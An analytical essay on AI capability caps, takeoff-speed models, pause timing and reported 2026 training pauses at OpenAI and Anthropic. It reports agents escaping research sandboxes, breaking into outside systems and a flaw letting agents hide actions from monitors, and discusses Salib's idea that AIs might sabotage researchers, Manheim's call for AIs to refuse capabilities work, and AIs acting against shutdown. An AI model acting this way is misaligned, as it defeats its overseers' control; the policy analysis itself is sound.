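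Autonomy seems by far the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to add. No short program will make a protein designer good at law, so a narrow system is likely to stay narrow, although a general system could use it as a tool. A general assistant that waits for instructions offers the weakest protection and is also what most customers want. Aguirre expects people to combine tools and wants them to keep human oversight when they do. Liability would discourage companies from removing that oversight, but probably not a careless individual or a hostile government. Drexler accepted that somebody might build dangerous agents anyway, but argued that a world that already had plentiful advanced services could defend itself against them.

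### Would a human-level system want to improve itself?

These caps all restrain people. A system able to improve itself might have its own reasons to do so, and If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual one, that almost any goal is easier to achieve for someone smarter. But in the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Tallinn noted that an AI in the middle of a takeoff would probably face its own version of the alignment problem, because it would have to make sure that its successor shared its goals.

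*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) predicts from this that progress will pause at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Salib, a law professor, uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and could build a better version of itself. It might copy its training objective into the successor, but if that objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two become rivals, and the successor is stronger. The AI could avoid this by sharing a single objective with its successor, or by modifying itself. Even then, a system can learn to pursue something other than its training objective. Researchers once trained an AI to open chests in settings with fewer keys than chests. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening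 the last chest, because it had learned to value keys. The paper-clip AI might similarly have come to value bending metal, while its successor, looking for more efficient methods, might come to value casting it. The first AI can't copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that it can't read any better than people can.

Salib then argues that understanding this danger is easier than building a better AI, which is easier than making a better AI share one's goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquires these abilities in order of difficulty will see the danger before it can build a successor, and will hold back until it has solved alignment. He adds that if alignment turned out to be the easy part, that would be good for people too.

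One reply is that many improvements don't put a system's goals at risk. An AI could use faster chips, better tools or short-lived copies of itself without changing its parameters. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would compete with each other, that building better hardware would attract attention, and that a mind running at a very different speed might develop different priorities. He also expects these gains to be smaller than those from redesigning the AI. However, the Astra scores show that changes to memory alone can make a large difference, and such changes wouldn't obviously alter what a model pursues.

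An AI might also build more capable successors in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first human-level systems could build a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust, and then let it do the same. The suggestion concerns AI that already does what people want, but an AI with other goals could use the same method. If it worked, that AI would have solved alignment for itself, and its successors would share its goals rather than ours. Salib's pause is therefore useful only if people solve alignment first.

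Other fears could also outweigh an AI's fear of a successor. Companies replace their models every few months, so an AI that expects its developers to shut it down might prefer to build an imperfect successor rather than have none. And if 99 out of 100 AI systems chose not to build a successor, the hundredth still could. But Salib thinks AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code or predict the behaviour of exact copies, and because there might be only a few of them at first.

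The most practical objection is that people order the improvements. AI systems already do much of the work on their successors because their developers tell them to, whatever reasons the systems might have to refuse. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges them to refuse until alignment is solved, but he says the argument is unlikely to persuade current systems, which lack the necessary agency.

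Salib acknowledges this difficulty and suggests that AI systems might stop people too, by corrupting researchers' data, planting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. Such sabotage might hold AI at human level for a while. But the developers would already have lost control of their systems, and would not decide when the plateau ended.

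## What does the speed of takeoff imply for a capability cap?

A capability cap takes time to work. Somebody has to notice that AI is near the limit, governments or companies have to decide to act, and developers have to stop. AI keeps improving during this lag, so a cap needs a safety margin, and a faster takeoff requires a larger one.

The economist Li Gan has a model of takeoff that is simple enough to work the margin out. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts capability on a scale, *F*, which is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. In words, his equation is:

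speed of progress = productivity of research × square root of the computing power used for research

Research speed is proportional to research productivity and to the square root of computing power. Computing power doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every year. Productivity rises as AI improves, and is ten times as high at the end of the scale as at the start. If nobody slows progress down, AI goes from the start of the scale to the end in 18 months, and research is then 28 times faster than it was at the start.

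Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. He says that his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. He also invented the scale. An *F* of 0.5 means that AI research is about 3.2 times as productive as it was at the Automated Coder, with the same computing power, and not that AI is "half as capable".

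### How far does AI get before it stops?

Gan's equations give a formula for the path at full speed, with *t* in months since the Automated Coder:

1 − 10^(−*F*) = 0.492 × (2^(*t*/12) − 1)

Under this formula, the first quarter of the scale takes about 11 months, and the next three quarters take about 4, 2 and 1 months. Gan does not report these figures, which are calculated from the formula.

Suppose a government decides that AI should go no further than 0.5, and orders a stop on the day AI reaches that level. If the order takes a month to take effect, AI stops at 0.61. If it takes two months, AI stops at 0.76, and if it takes three, AI reaches about 1, so the whole passage is over before the order takes effect. The same three-month delay does much less harm if the order comes earlier, since AI stops at 0.41 if the order is given at 0.25.

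Much of this overshoot comes from AI speeding up AI research. If the passage still took 18 months but better AI didn't speed up research, a stop ordered at 0.5 with a three-month lag would take effect at 0.70.

The rule is that the cap has to be below the dangerous level by at least as much as AI will improve during the lag. This table shows how far along the scale AI can be, at the latest, when the order goes out:

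| Dangerous level | 1-month lag | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

With a lag of a year, the order has to go out almost as soon as the Automated Coder exists, and it hardly matters which level of capability is dangerous. A company can stop its own training run well within the shortest lag in the table, but a national regulator that must first win a court case could easily need six months, and a worldwide agreement even longer. A worldwide cap therefore has to be lower than a single company's cap to keep AI below the same dangerous level.

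The table also assumes that everyone knows exactly where AI is on the scale. Tests can badly underestimate a system's capabilities, as they did with GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness, so a cap has to allow for that error as well as the lag.

A slower takeoff reduces the margin a cap needs, but how much depends on where the extra time falls. Gan also runs his scenario with a passage of 36 months. By the same arithmetic, nearly 15 of the 18 extra months fall in the first quarter of the scale, because computing power keeps doubling and has grown 64-fold by the end. If a stop is ordered at 0.5 and takes three months to work, capability still reaches 0.79. If the passage took 15 years with the same shape as in the 18-month scenario, capability would reach only 0.53 after the same stop order, and a cap could be set quite close to the dangerous level.

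At the other extreme, a takeoff of that shape could last 18 weeks. With a three-month lag, the order would have to go out in the first five weeks, before AI reached 0.08, just to stop short of top-expert-dominating AI. Nobody could run a cap like that by reacting to AI's progress. People would have to agree on the stop before takeoff began, and the sensible place for it would be at or below the Automated Coder.

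Both extremes are plausible enough to consider. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this passage range from 9 to 18 months, while its 90th-percentile forecasts range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

### The danger of having AI and the danger of improving it

How much a stop helps depends on the kind of danger. **State hazard** is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it builds up month by month. **Step hazard** is the danger of building a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The distinction comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that Ord calls step hazard "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

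Suppose that AI has to go through three steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that the systems in use add a further 1 per cent chance each month. Together the steps carry a risk of about 14 per cent, whether they take three months or three years. The systems in use add a risk of about 3 per cent over three months and 30 per cent over three years. On these numbers, a slow takeoff is much more dangerous than a fast one unless people use the time to make AI safer.

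*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes this point more generally. If risky technology already exists, stopping technological progress leaves that risk in place, though much of the earlier work assumed that stopping was perfectly safe. Further progress can lower the risk by producing remedies sooner, or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The rate of progress with the least risk is therefore usually above zero. This is a serious objection to stopping all progress, but a weaker objection to a cap that stops only the improvement of frontier AI and lets safety research continue.

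Gan models safety research as a stock of knowledge that reduces both hazards at every later level. In his scenario, a month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of the remaining danger. At full speed, the chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during the passage is 75 per cent, again a judgement from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumes that half of this danger is state hazard and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the scale, which takes three months. Other forecasters, answering somewhat different questions, put the danger from AI much lower. Gan mentions 25 per cent from one group and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers.

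Under these assumptions, the risk depends heavily on the level at which AI is stopped. Suppose developers reach some level at full speed, stop there for good, and move their computing power from improving AI to safety research. The risk from then on, calculated from Gan's equations, is about 1 per cent if they stop at the Automated Coder, 7 per cent at an *F* of 0.25, 25 per cent at 0.5 and 63 per cent at 0.75. If an order meant to stop AI at 0.5 took effect only at 0.76, the remaining risk would more than double.

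The figures are finite only because safety research keeps reducing the danger. If that research achieved nothing more after the stop, a plateau at 0.5 would carry a risk of about 5 per cent a month, or 47 per cent over the first year. The figures also depend on an even split between the two hazards, which nobody has measured. If state hazard made up a tenth of the danger instead of half, the 25 per cent risk would fall to about 6 per cent. The height of a plateau is therefore much less worrying if AI is dangerous mainly while it is changing than if a capable system is dangerous just by being in use.

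### Should a pause come early or late?

If a cap is temporary, people also have to choose when to use it. In Gan's model, a month's pause reduces the remaining danger by whatever safety research achieves that month, but adds a month of state hazard. At the Automated Coder, most of the danger lies ahead and the state hazard is low, so a month's pause cuts the risk from 75 per cent to about 72. By month 15.9, when *F* is about 0.59, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes things worse, because the current system is so dangerous and so little of the passage remains. Moving the research computing power into safety delays this point by less than a month.

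Pausing for a year at the Automated Coder stage, and moving the freed computing power into safety research, reduces the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. This assumes that developers then follow their original path exactly one year late. In the main scenario, starting the pause later does not reduce the risk any further.

Gan tests two reasons for waiting. Safety research might be more productive with better AI to study and to help with the work, and what people learn from a weak system might not apply to a strong one. If the productivity of safety research triples over the passage, pausing at once is still best. If half of the early knowledge is lost along the way, the best start moves to month 2, with almost no gain. If both are true, it moves to month 9, but pausing then still leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause. For this small gain, a government would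 have to stop AI development when it was moving faster.

One assumption behind these results favours early pauses. Gan's main scenario counts danger only until top-expert-dominating AI arrives, which assumes that this AI will still be under control and will make its successors safe. If the danger continues after that, knowledge gained late in the transition can still reduce risk for a long time, so a late pause is worth more.

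#### Three checks

A pause can reduce the total risk and still allow some terrible months. The AI Futures Project has therefore suggested a ceiling on the risk that each company may impose per month, with 1 per cent as an example. Gan's ceiling is a little looser, at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, and he derives three checks that a pause must pass to keep AI below it:

1. The danger must not have exceeded the ceiling before the pause begins.
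2. The system that developers hold during the pause must itself be below the ceiling.
3. The pause must last long enough for safety research to keep the rest of the passage below the ceiling, without giving a rival time to catch up. Gan allows a year, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need if the leader stopped.

No pause passes all the checks at this ceiling. Takeoff at full speed exceeds the ceiling from month 13, when *F* is only about 0.35, so a later pause fails the first check. An immediate pause fails the third, because it would need 17 months of safety research and has only 12. Gan also tries a ceiling three times as high, in the version where late safety research is more productive and early knowledge fades. Pauses then pass if they begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. A government would have to start the pause within a window of about ten weeks, while AI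 was improving faster every week.

Developers can do better if they also change how they work after the pause. Under a policy that Gan calls learn-then-replay, they spend the first year using all their computing power for safety research. By then they have four times as much, so they can repeat the original path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This keeps the danger below the ceiling throughout and leaves a risk of 2 per cent. Customers get no service until month 30, but over five years they lose only 13 per cent of the value of the services.

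These results depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows. If it provides less than 57 per cent of what the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. If it provides none, some ways of slowing down are worse than full speed. One proposal, which would make companies do their research with AI models that are many months old, would add 16.8 percentage points to the risk because it would prolong the most dangerous period.

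#### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues for moving quickly to the point where AGI could be deployed and pausing there. Bostrom expects safety research to go very fast for the first weeks or months of the pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Progress would stay fast for about another year, slow to its pre-AGI pace for several years, and then become very slow. A pause of months or a few years would therefore capture most of the benefit. A year of delay before AGI exists would improve safety less, because researchers would have to guess what the system will be like.

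In Bostrom's simplest model, the best delay is usually short. He assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with a safe one. Some people die during a delay, but the delay also reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone. If that chance starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes half of the remaining risk every year, his formula gives a best wait of about two and a half years. If research removes 99 per cent a year, the best wait is about nine months. At 10 per cent a year it is eight months, because waiting longer achieves too little, and at 1 per cent it is best not to wait at all.

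These answers depend on a moral choice. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which makes even a very high risk acceptable. In his simplest comparison, launching at once lengthens the average life, relative to never launching, if the chance of killing everyone is below 97 per cent. Someone who also counts everyone who might live later would accept far less risk and wait much longer. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he originally planned to include an analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but it would have made the text too long. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

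Bostrom's argument about phases does not depend on his ethics, though, and it seems to contradict Gan's. Some of the conflict is over definitions. Bostrom declines to define AGI precisely, and if an Automated Coder already gives safety researchers most of what they need, the best point to pause is about the same in both models. The rest of the conflict comes from different assumptions about state hazard. In Bostrom's main models, AI kills people only when somebody launches it, so researchers can keep a finished system in the laboratory for a year at no extra risk. In Gan's model, a system near the top of the scale is dangerous every month that it exists. Bostrom also considers the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous once AGI is near, and finds that this shortens the best pause.

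A late pause also requires the ability to stop quickly. In Gan's scenario the last quarter of the scale takes one month, so a government with a three-month lag that wants to pause just short of top-expert-dominating AI has to give the order at about 0.49 on that scale. Researchers would not yet have the system that was supposed to make the pause worthwhile. Bostrom's plan fits a slow takeoff, or a single developer that can stop itself within days. In a fast takeoff, a government that aims for a late pause will probably miss its intended stopping point.

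### What accumulates during a pause

Progress after a pause may be faster than it would have been without one. An overhang is whatever builds up during the pause and causes this speedup, such as new chips that developers aren't allowed to use for frontier training, or better algorithms they aren't allowed to apply at full scale.

In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the Automated Coder leaves developers with four times as much computing power, which doubles the speed of their research. If they then return to full speed, they reach top-expert-dominating AI in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause delays it by only five months. Stopping a second time is also harder. If an order to stop is given at 0.5 and takes two months to take effect, development halts at 0.95, compared with 0.76 without the pause. A safety margin set before a pause may therefore be too small afterward.

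The effect grows quickly with the length of the pause. If AI stays at 0.5 for five years while computing power keeps doubling every six months, developers end up with about a thousand times as much computing power. The formula then gives three days for the second half of the scale, which must be too short because developers would still need time to train and test each new system, as in Burtsev's model. But a takeoff after a long pause in AI, with uninterrupted growth in chips, would still be much faster than the one people stopped.

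In Gan's model, passing through the dangerous levels faster is safer, because AI spends less time at each one and the step hazard does not depend on speed. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the Automated Coder would reduce the risk by nearly 5 points, because AI would later pass through the worst levels more quickly. If the pause starts after month 12.8, the danger of waiting outweighs this gain.

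Gan points out that the result fails if rushed steps are more dangerous than careful ones. I think they probably are, because people have less time to test each system before they build the next. Bostrom adds that the world would have had no chance to learn from living with the intermediate systems.

Whether an overhang cancels the benefit of a pause therefore depends on three things: how much safer the pause has made AI, how much faster progress is afterwards, and how much the added speed increases the danger of each step. A year's pause at the start, even with the usual amount of safety research, removes nearly two thirds of the later danger. Progress is then twice as fast at first but only a third faster near the end, where most of the danger is. The danger of each step would have to rise steeply with speed to cancel the benefit. The benefit of the five-year plateau is much less certain.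 If safety research remains as productive as in the scenario, it divides the later danger by about 175. If it is half as productive, it divides the danger by only 13, while progress is about 30 times faster. In that case, if the danger of each step rises in proportion to speed, the steps are more dangerous than they would have been without the plateau.

People can avoid this by lifting the cap gradually. After a one-year pause, progress would follow its original path at its original speed if developers used only an eighth of their computing power for research. After a five-year pause, they would have to use less than a two-thousandth. But this limit would take as much enforcement as the pause did, and it would have to hold just when everyone expects the restrictions to end. The alternative is to limit the growth of computing power during the pause, so that there is less to restrict afterward.

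### Easier to stop, harder to want to

A slow takeoff helps a cap in several ways. More generations of AI come between the Automated Coder and the danger, so people can see a trend before it matters. Testers can spend months on each system, try several harnesses and repeat a result that looks wrong. The lag between an order and its effect does little harm. If a cap turns out to be set at the wrong level, there is time to change it.

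But a slow takeoff gives people less reason to stop on any particular day. Suppose the 15-year version of Gan's scenario produces a new system every three months. That makes 60 systems, each on average less than 0.02 above the one before. A regulator who asks whether the latest system is noticeably more dangerous than the last will answer no nearly every time, and will end up approving the whole rise in capability. To enforce a cap, the regulator has to compare each system with a fixed level, and people have to defend that level when the new system is useful and the last one did no harm.

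They might have to do so for years. Companies waiting to sell the next system would cite every harmless release to each new government as evidence that the cap was too low. Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire begins with this problem. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. He also warns that people who call for a pause lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows.

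Based on the calculations above, an early pause is better, because holding AI at a plateau is least dangerous then and the measures for stopping development have time to work. Political support is probably weakest then, though, because little has gone wrong yet. A fast takeoff might frighten people into acting, but it would leave them only a few weeks to do so.

A slow takeoff also gives other developers more time to catch up. Gan finds that a leading developer that stops alone can stay ahead for only about a year in his scenario, and that an agreement to stop together gets harder to police as each side accumulates chips.

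## Can one developer or one country hold back alone?

Developers can stop training, and in 2026 the two leading American companies did so several times. But each stop covered only part of the work and lasted weeks, and competitors carried on. According to Gan's model, a country might be able to stop for about a year before its main rival caught up. Some ways of slowing down alone, however, would make the world less safe.

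### OpenAI's summer

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a computing service that it used for training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, before resuming this work piece by piece. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

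During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, less than six weeks after the July shutdown, once it had put new security requirements in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

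Under the new safeguards, short pauses are part of normal procedure. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

One of the summer's decisions did depend on a capability level. On 7 August OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the "critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

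Of the year's stops, this came closest to a capability cap, but the threshold allowed OpenAI to proceed once its safeguards were adequate. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were now good enough. It released the model two days later, in a launch that Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, and a company that sets its own limit can revise that limit just when a model reaches it.

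### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models. OpenAI announced it a few days later, hours after disclosing that it was investigating how its agents had behaved on American government websites over the summer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that the company expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

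OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the pause. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and some succeeded. They found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and barred internet access before resuming training.

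OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also describes a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

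During the September pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than Astra in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Shelving the release keeps the model from customers, but it does not undo the advance in OpenAI's own capabilities or prevent the company from using the model to help build its successor.

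### Anthropic's delays

In mid-August Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's halt, but noted that neither company was stopping altogether. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models, too, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests.

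On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Unlike Anthropic's previous stop, this one did not follow an incident. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay.

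A six-week delay now means giving up more progress than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that pace, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve the year before.

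Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model to make future models more capable. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait lengthens the delay in Burtsev's model. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year delay, a lead takes at least 10 months to double. Adding the full wait to each cycle raises that minimum to 11 months if the wait is 14 days and 15 months if it is 90. If the cycle took only a month, the same waits would raise the minimum from 7 weeks to 11 and 29 weeks. A fixed wait therefore slows the feedback proportionally more when the cycle is shorter, though developers can still use the previous model for research during the wait.

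Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. No outsider saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough and what counts as safety work during the 14 days. The article accepts that something was postponed, because the company had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But it points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and new versions of the Fable and Mythos models followed on 9 November.

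### What kind of evidence is this?

The 2026 pauses show that a company can stop within days if it wants to, and that it can accept some commercial cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

They are much weaker evidence that a developer could stay at a plateau. The stops at OpenAI lasted from 11 days to a few weeks, and most followed incidents. They were meant to make the next increase in capability safer, and the increase went ahead once the repairs were done. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner defends this approach. She says pacing means that companies take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By her test, the stops may have been a success. But a lasting cap would require a company to give up a model that it believes it could release safely, and a company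 that pauses until it has fixed a known fault has not had to do that.

### From pledges to discretion

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

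There is a reasonable argument for this exception. If a developer in second place stops, the frontier keeps advancing, and a more careful company loses its influence over how it advances. But the exception covers almost every real case. Amodei himself writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If they all followed the new rule, each could truthfully say that its lead was too small, and none would ever have to stop.

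The newsletter Transformer's headline *The end of voluntary pauses* was premature, since Anthropic paused twice in the following nine months. Both pauses were voluntary, though, and Anthropic could choose differently if its competitive position changes. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

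By the summer, companies were talking about slowing down together. According to Axios, all the frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes as a call only to prepare for the possibility of pacing. Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for coordinated pacing that might gain an extra year or two. He proposed independent evaluators embedded in each company, then coordination across the industry, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators with the same access as employees could partly answer the complaint that nobody can tell whether a company has paused.

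In his November essay, Amodei still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He now wants the law to require what companies cannot be relied on to do voluntarily. For example, it would ban training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

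Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the clearest proposal on 22 November, when he suggested that developers agree not to pass a common capability limit until they can monitor their models better. One possible measure is a model's error in predicting the next piece of text in a fixed test, where a lower score is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not know which, and he is not proposing that range as the limit. Exame notes two difficulties: each company uses different data, and improvements made after pretraining can raise a model's capability without changing the score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

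We can only guess whether competitors would follow a company that stopped first. One commenter in *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* thinks that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, might cooperate if somebody got serious about pausing, because he has often called superintelligence dangerous. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators, but that promise does not require a company to slow down.

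### How long does a lead last?

A government could make all its companies stop, but foreign competitors would remain. In Gan's main scenario, a rival country is six months behind and gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead.

This happens because the rival has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows. Suppose that the rival is six steps behind and that both countries advance one step a month. The rival makes 0.2 steps a month through its own research and 0.8 by learning from the leader, and the amount it learns is proportional to the remaining gap. When the leader stops, the rival closes the first three steps in just under four months. By then it is learning half as much, so its speed has fallen to 0.6 steps a month, and near the end it falls almost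 to 0.2. The last three steps take more than eight months. A rival that made all its progress through its own research would have continued at one step a month and caught up in six months.

The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and works out how much knowledge must be spreading for both to be true. Nobody has measured the 81 per cent directly. He also calculates what happens if the rival is still six months behind but depends less on the leader:

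| Share of the rival's initial progress that comes from the leader | Months to catch a leader that has stopped |
|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |
| None, and the rival has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |

Competition between American companies probably resembles the last row more than the first, since these companies have large computing resources and strong research staff. If the lead is three months instead of six, Gan's formula for that row gives a catch-up time of about 2.6 months. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. A single developer therefore has much less time than a country.

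A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead for much longer. In Gan's scenario, the rival's own research is 13 per cent as fast as the leader's at the same capability and date. Since research speed depends on the square root of computing power, the leader could cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from half to just under 1 per cent without being overtaken. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving no time to react if the rival did something unexpected.

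A government can also try to lengthen the lead. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads raises the rival's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the rival's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security at AI companies helps lengthen the lead and also improves safety.

### Restraint at home can raise the risk

If both countries race in Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and does safety research, it falls to 29 per cent. But two other rules that make the leader's own AI safer make the world as a whole more dangerous:

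| Leader's policy | Risk from the leader's AI, with no rival | Risk to the world, with a rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 65% | 97% |
| Research must use older AI models | 68% | 87% |

Both rules slow the leader most in the last part of the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. The rival continues at full speed, learns from the leader and nearly catches up. Gan assumes that the rival's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's does at full speed. For months, both then have highly capable AI that is poorly controlled. The rival's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the race to 47 under the ceiling.

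The rule about older models is a stronger version of Amodei's waiting period. Gan's result suggests that a long waiting period in American law could backfire if China had none. It does not show that a wait of 14 or even 90 days would backfire, because his rule sets research back by much more. A rule that slows development evenly does better. If the leader puts 5 per cent of its computing power into capability research throughout, 25 per cent into safety and the rest into serving customers, the risk to the world is 41 per cent.

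Most of these gains depend on the large assumption that the first country to reach top-expert-dominating AI ends the danger from both countries, for example by using its AI for defence. If the rival's programme remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, the risk is 99 per cent in a race and 94 per cent if the leader pauses for a year. In that case, one country's restraint reduces the risk only slightly unless the other country also becomes safer.

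### Does slowing the United States slow China?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more hopeful about acting first. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he argues that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He says Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress also slows China's.

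Gan's model supports the claim about speed. A rival that gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader must slow down when the leader stops, but not immediately, because it can keep learning from the leader's existing work until it catches up. Its own research continues after that. One measure on Kokotajlo's list would make companies use 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and at most 20 per cent for research and development. If all of that 20 per cent went into capability research, the leader in Gan's model would start at about 63 per cent of full speed, which is still several times faster than the rival's own research.

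Gan and Kokotajlo differ most over what a lead is for. In Gan's view, the leader can hold back only until its rival catches up. Kokotajlo wants other countries and companies to catch up, because he fears a few people controlling all the most capable AI. He also wants developers to publish how they train their models. If an agreement bound both the United States and China, publishing would help each see what the other was doing. But if American companies published before China had agreed to anything, knowledge would spread faster and the lead would disappear sooner, leaving the United States less time to persuade China to join.

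## Could an international agreement hold the frontier at a fixed level?

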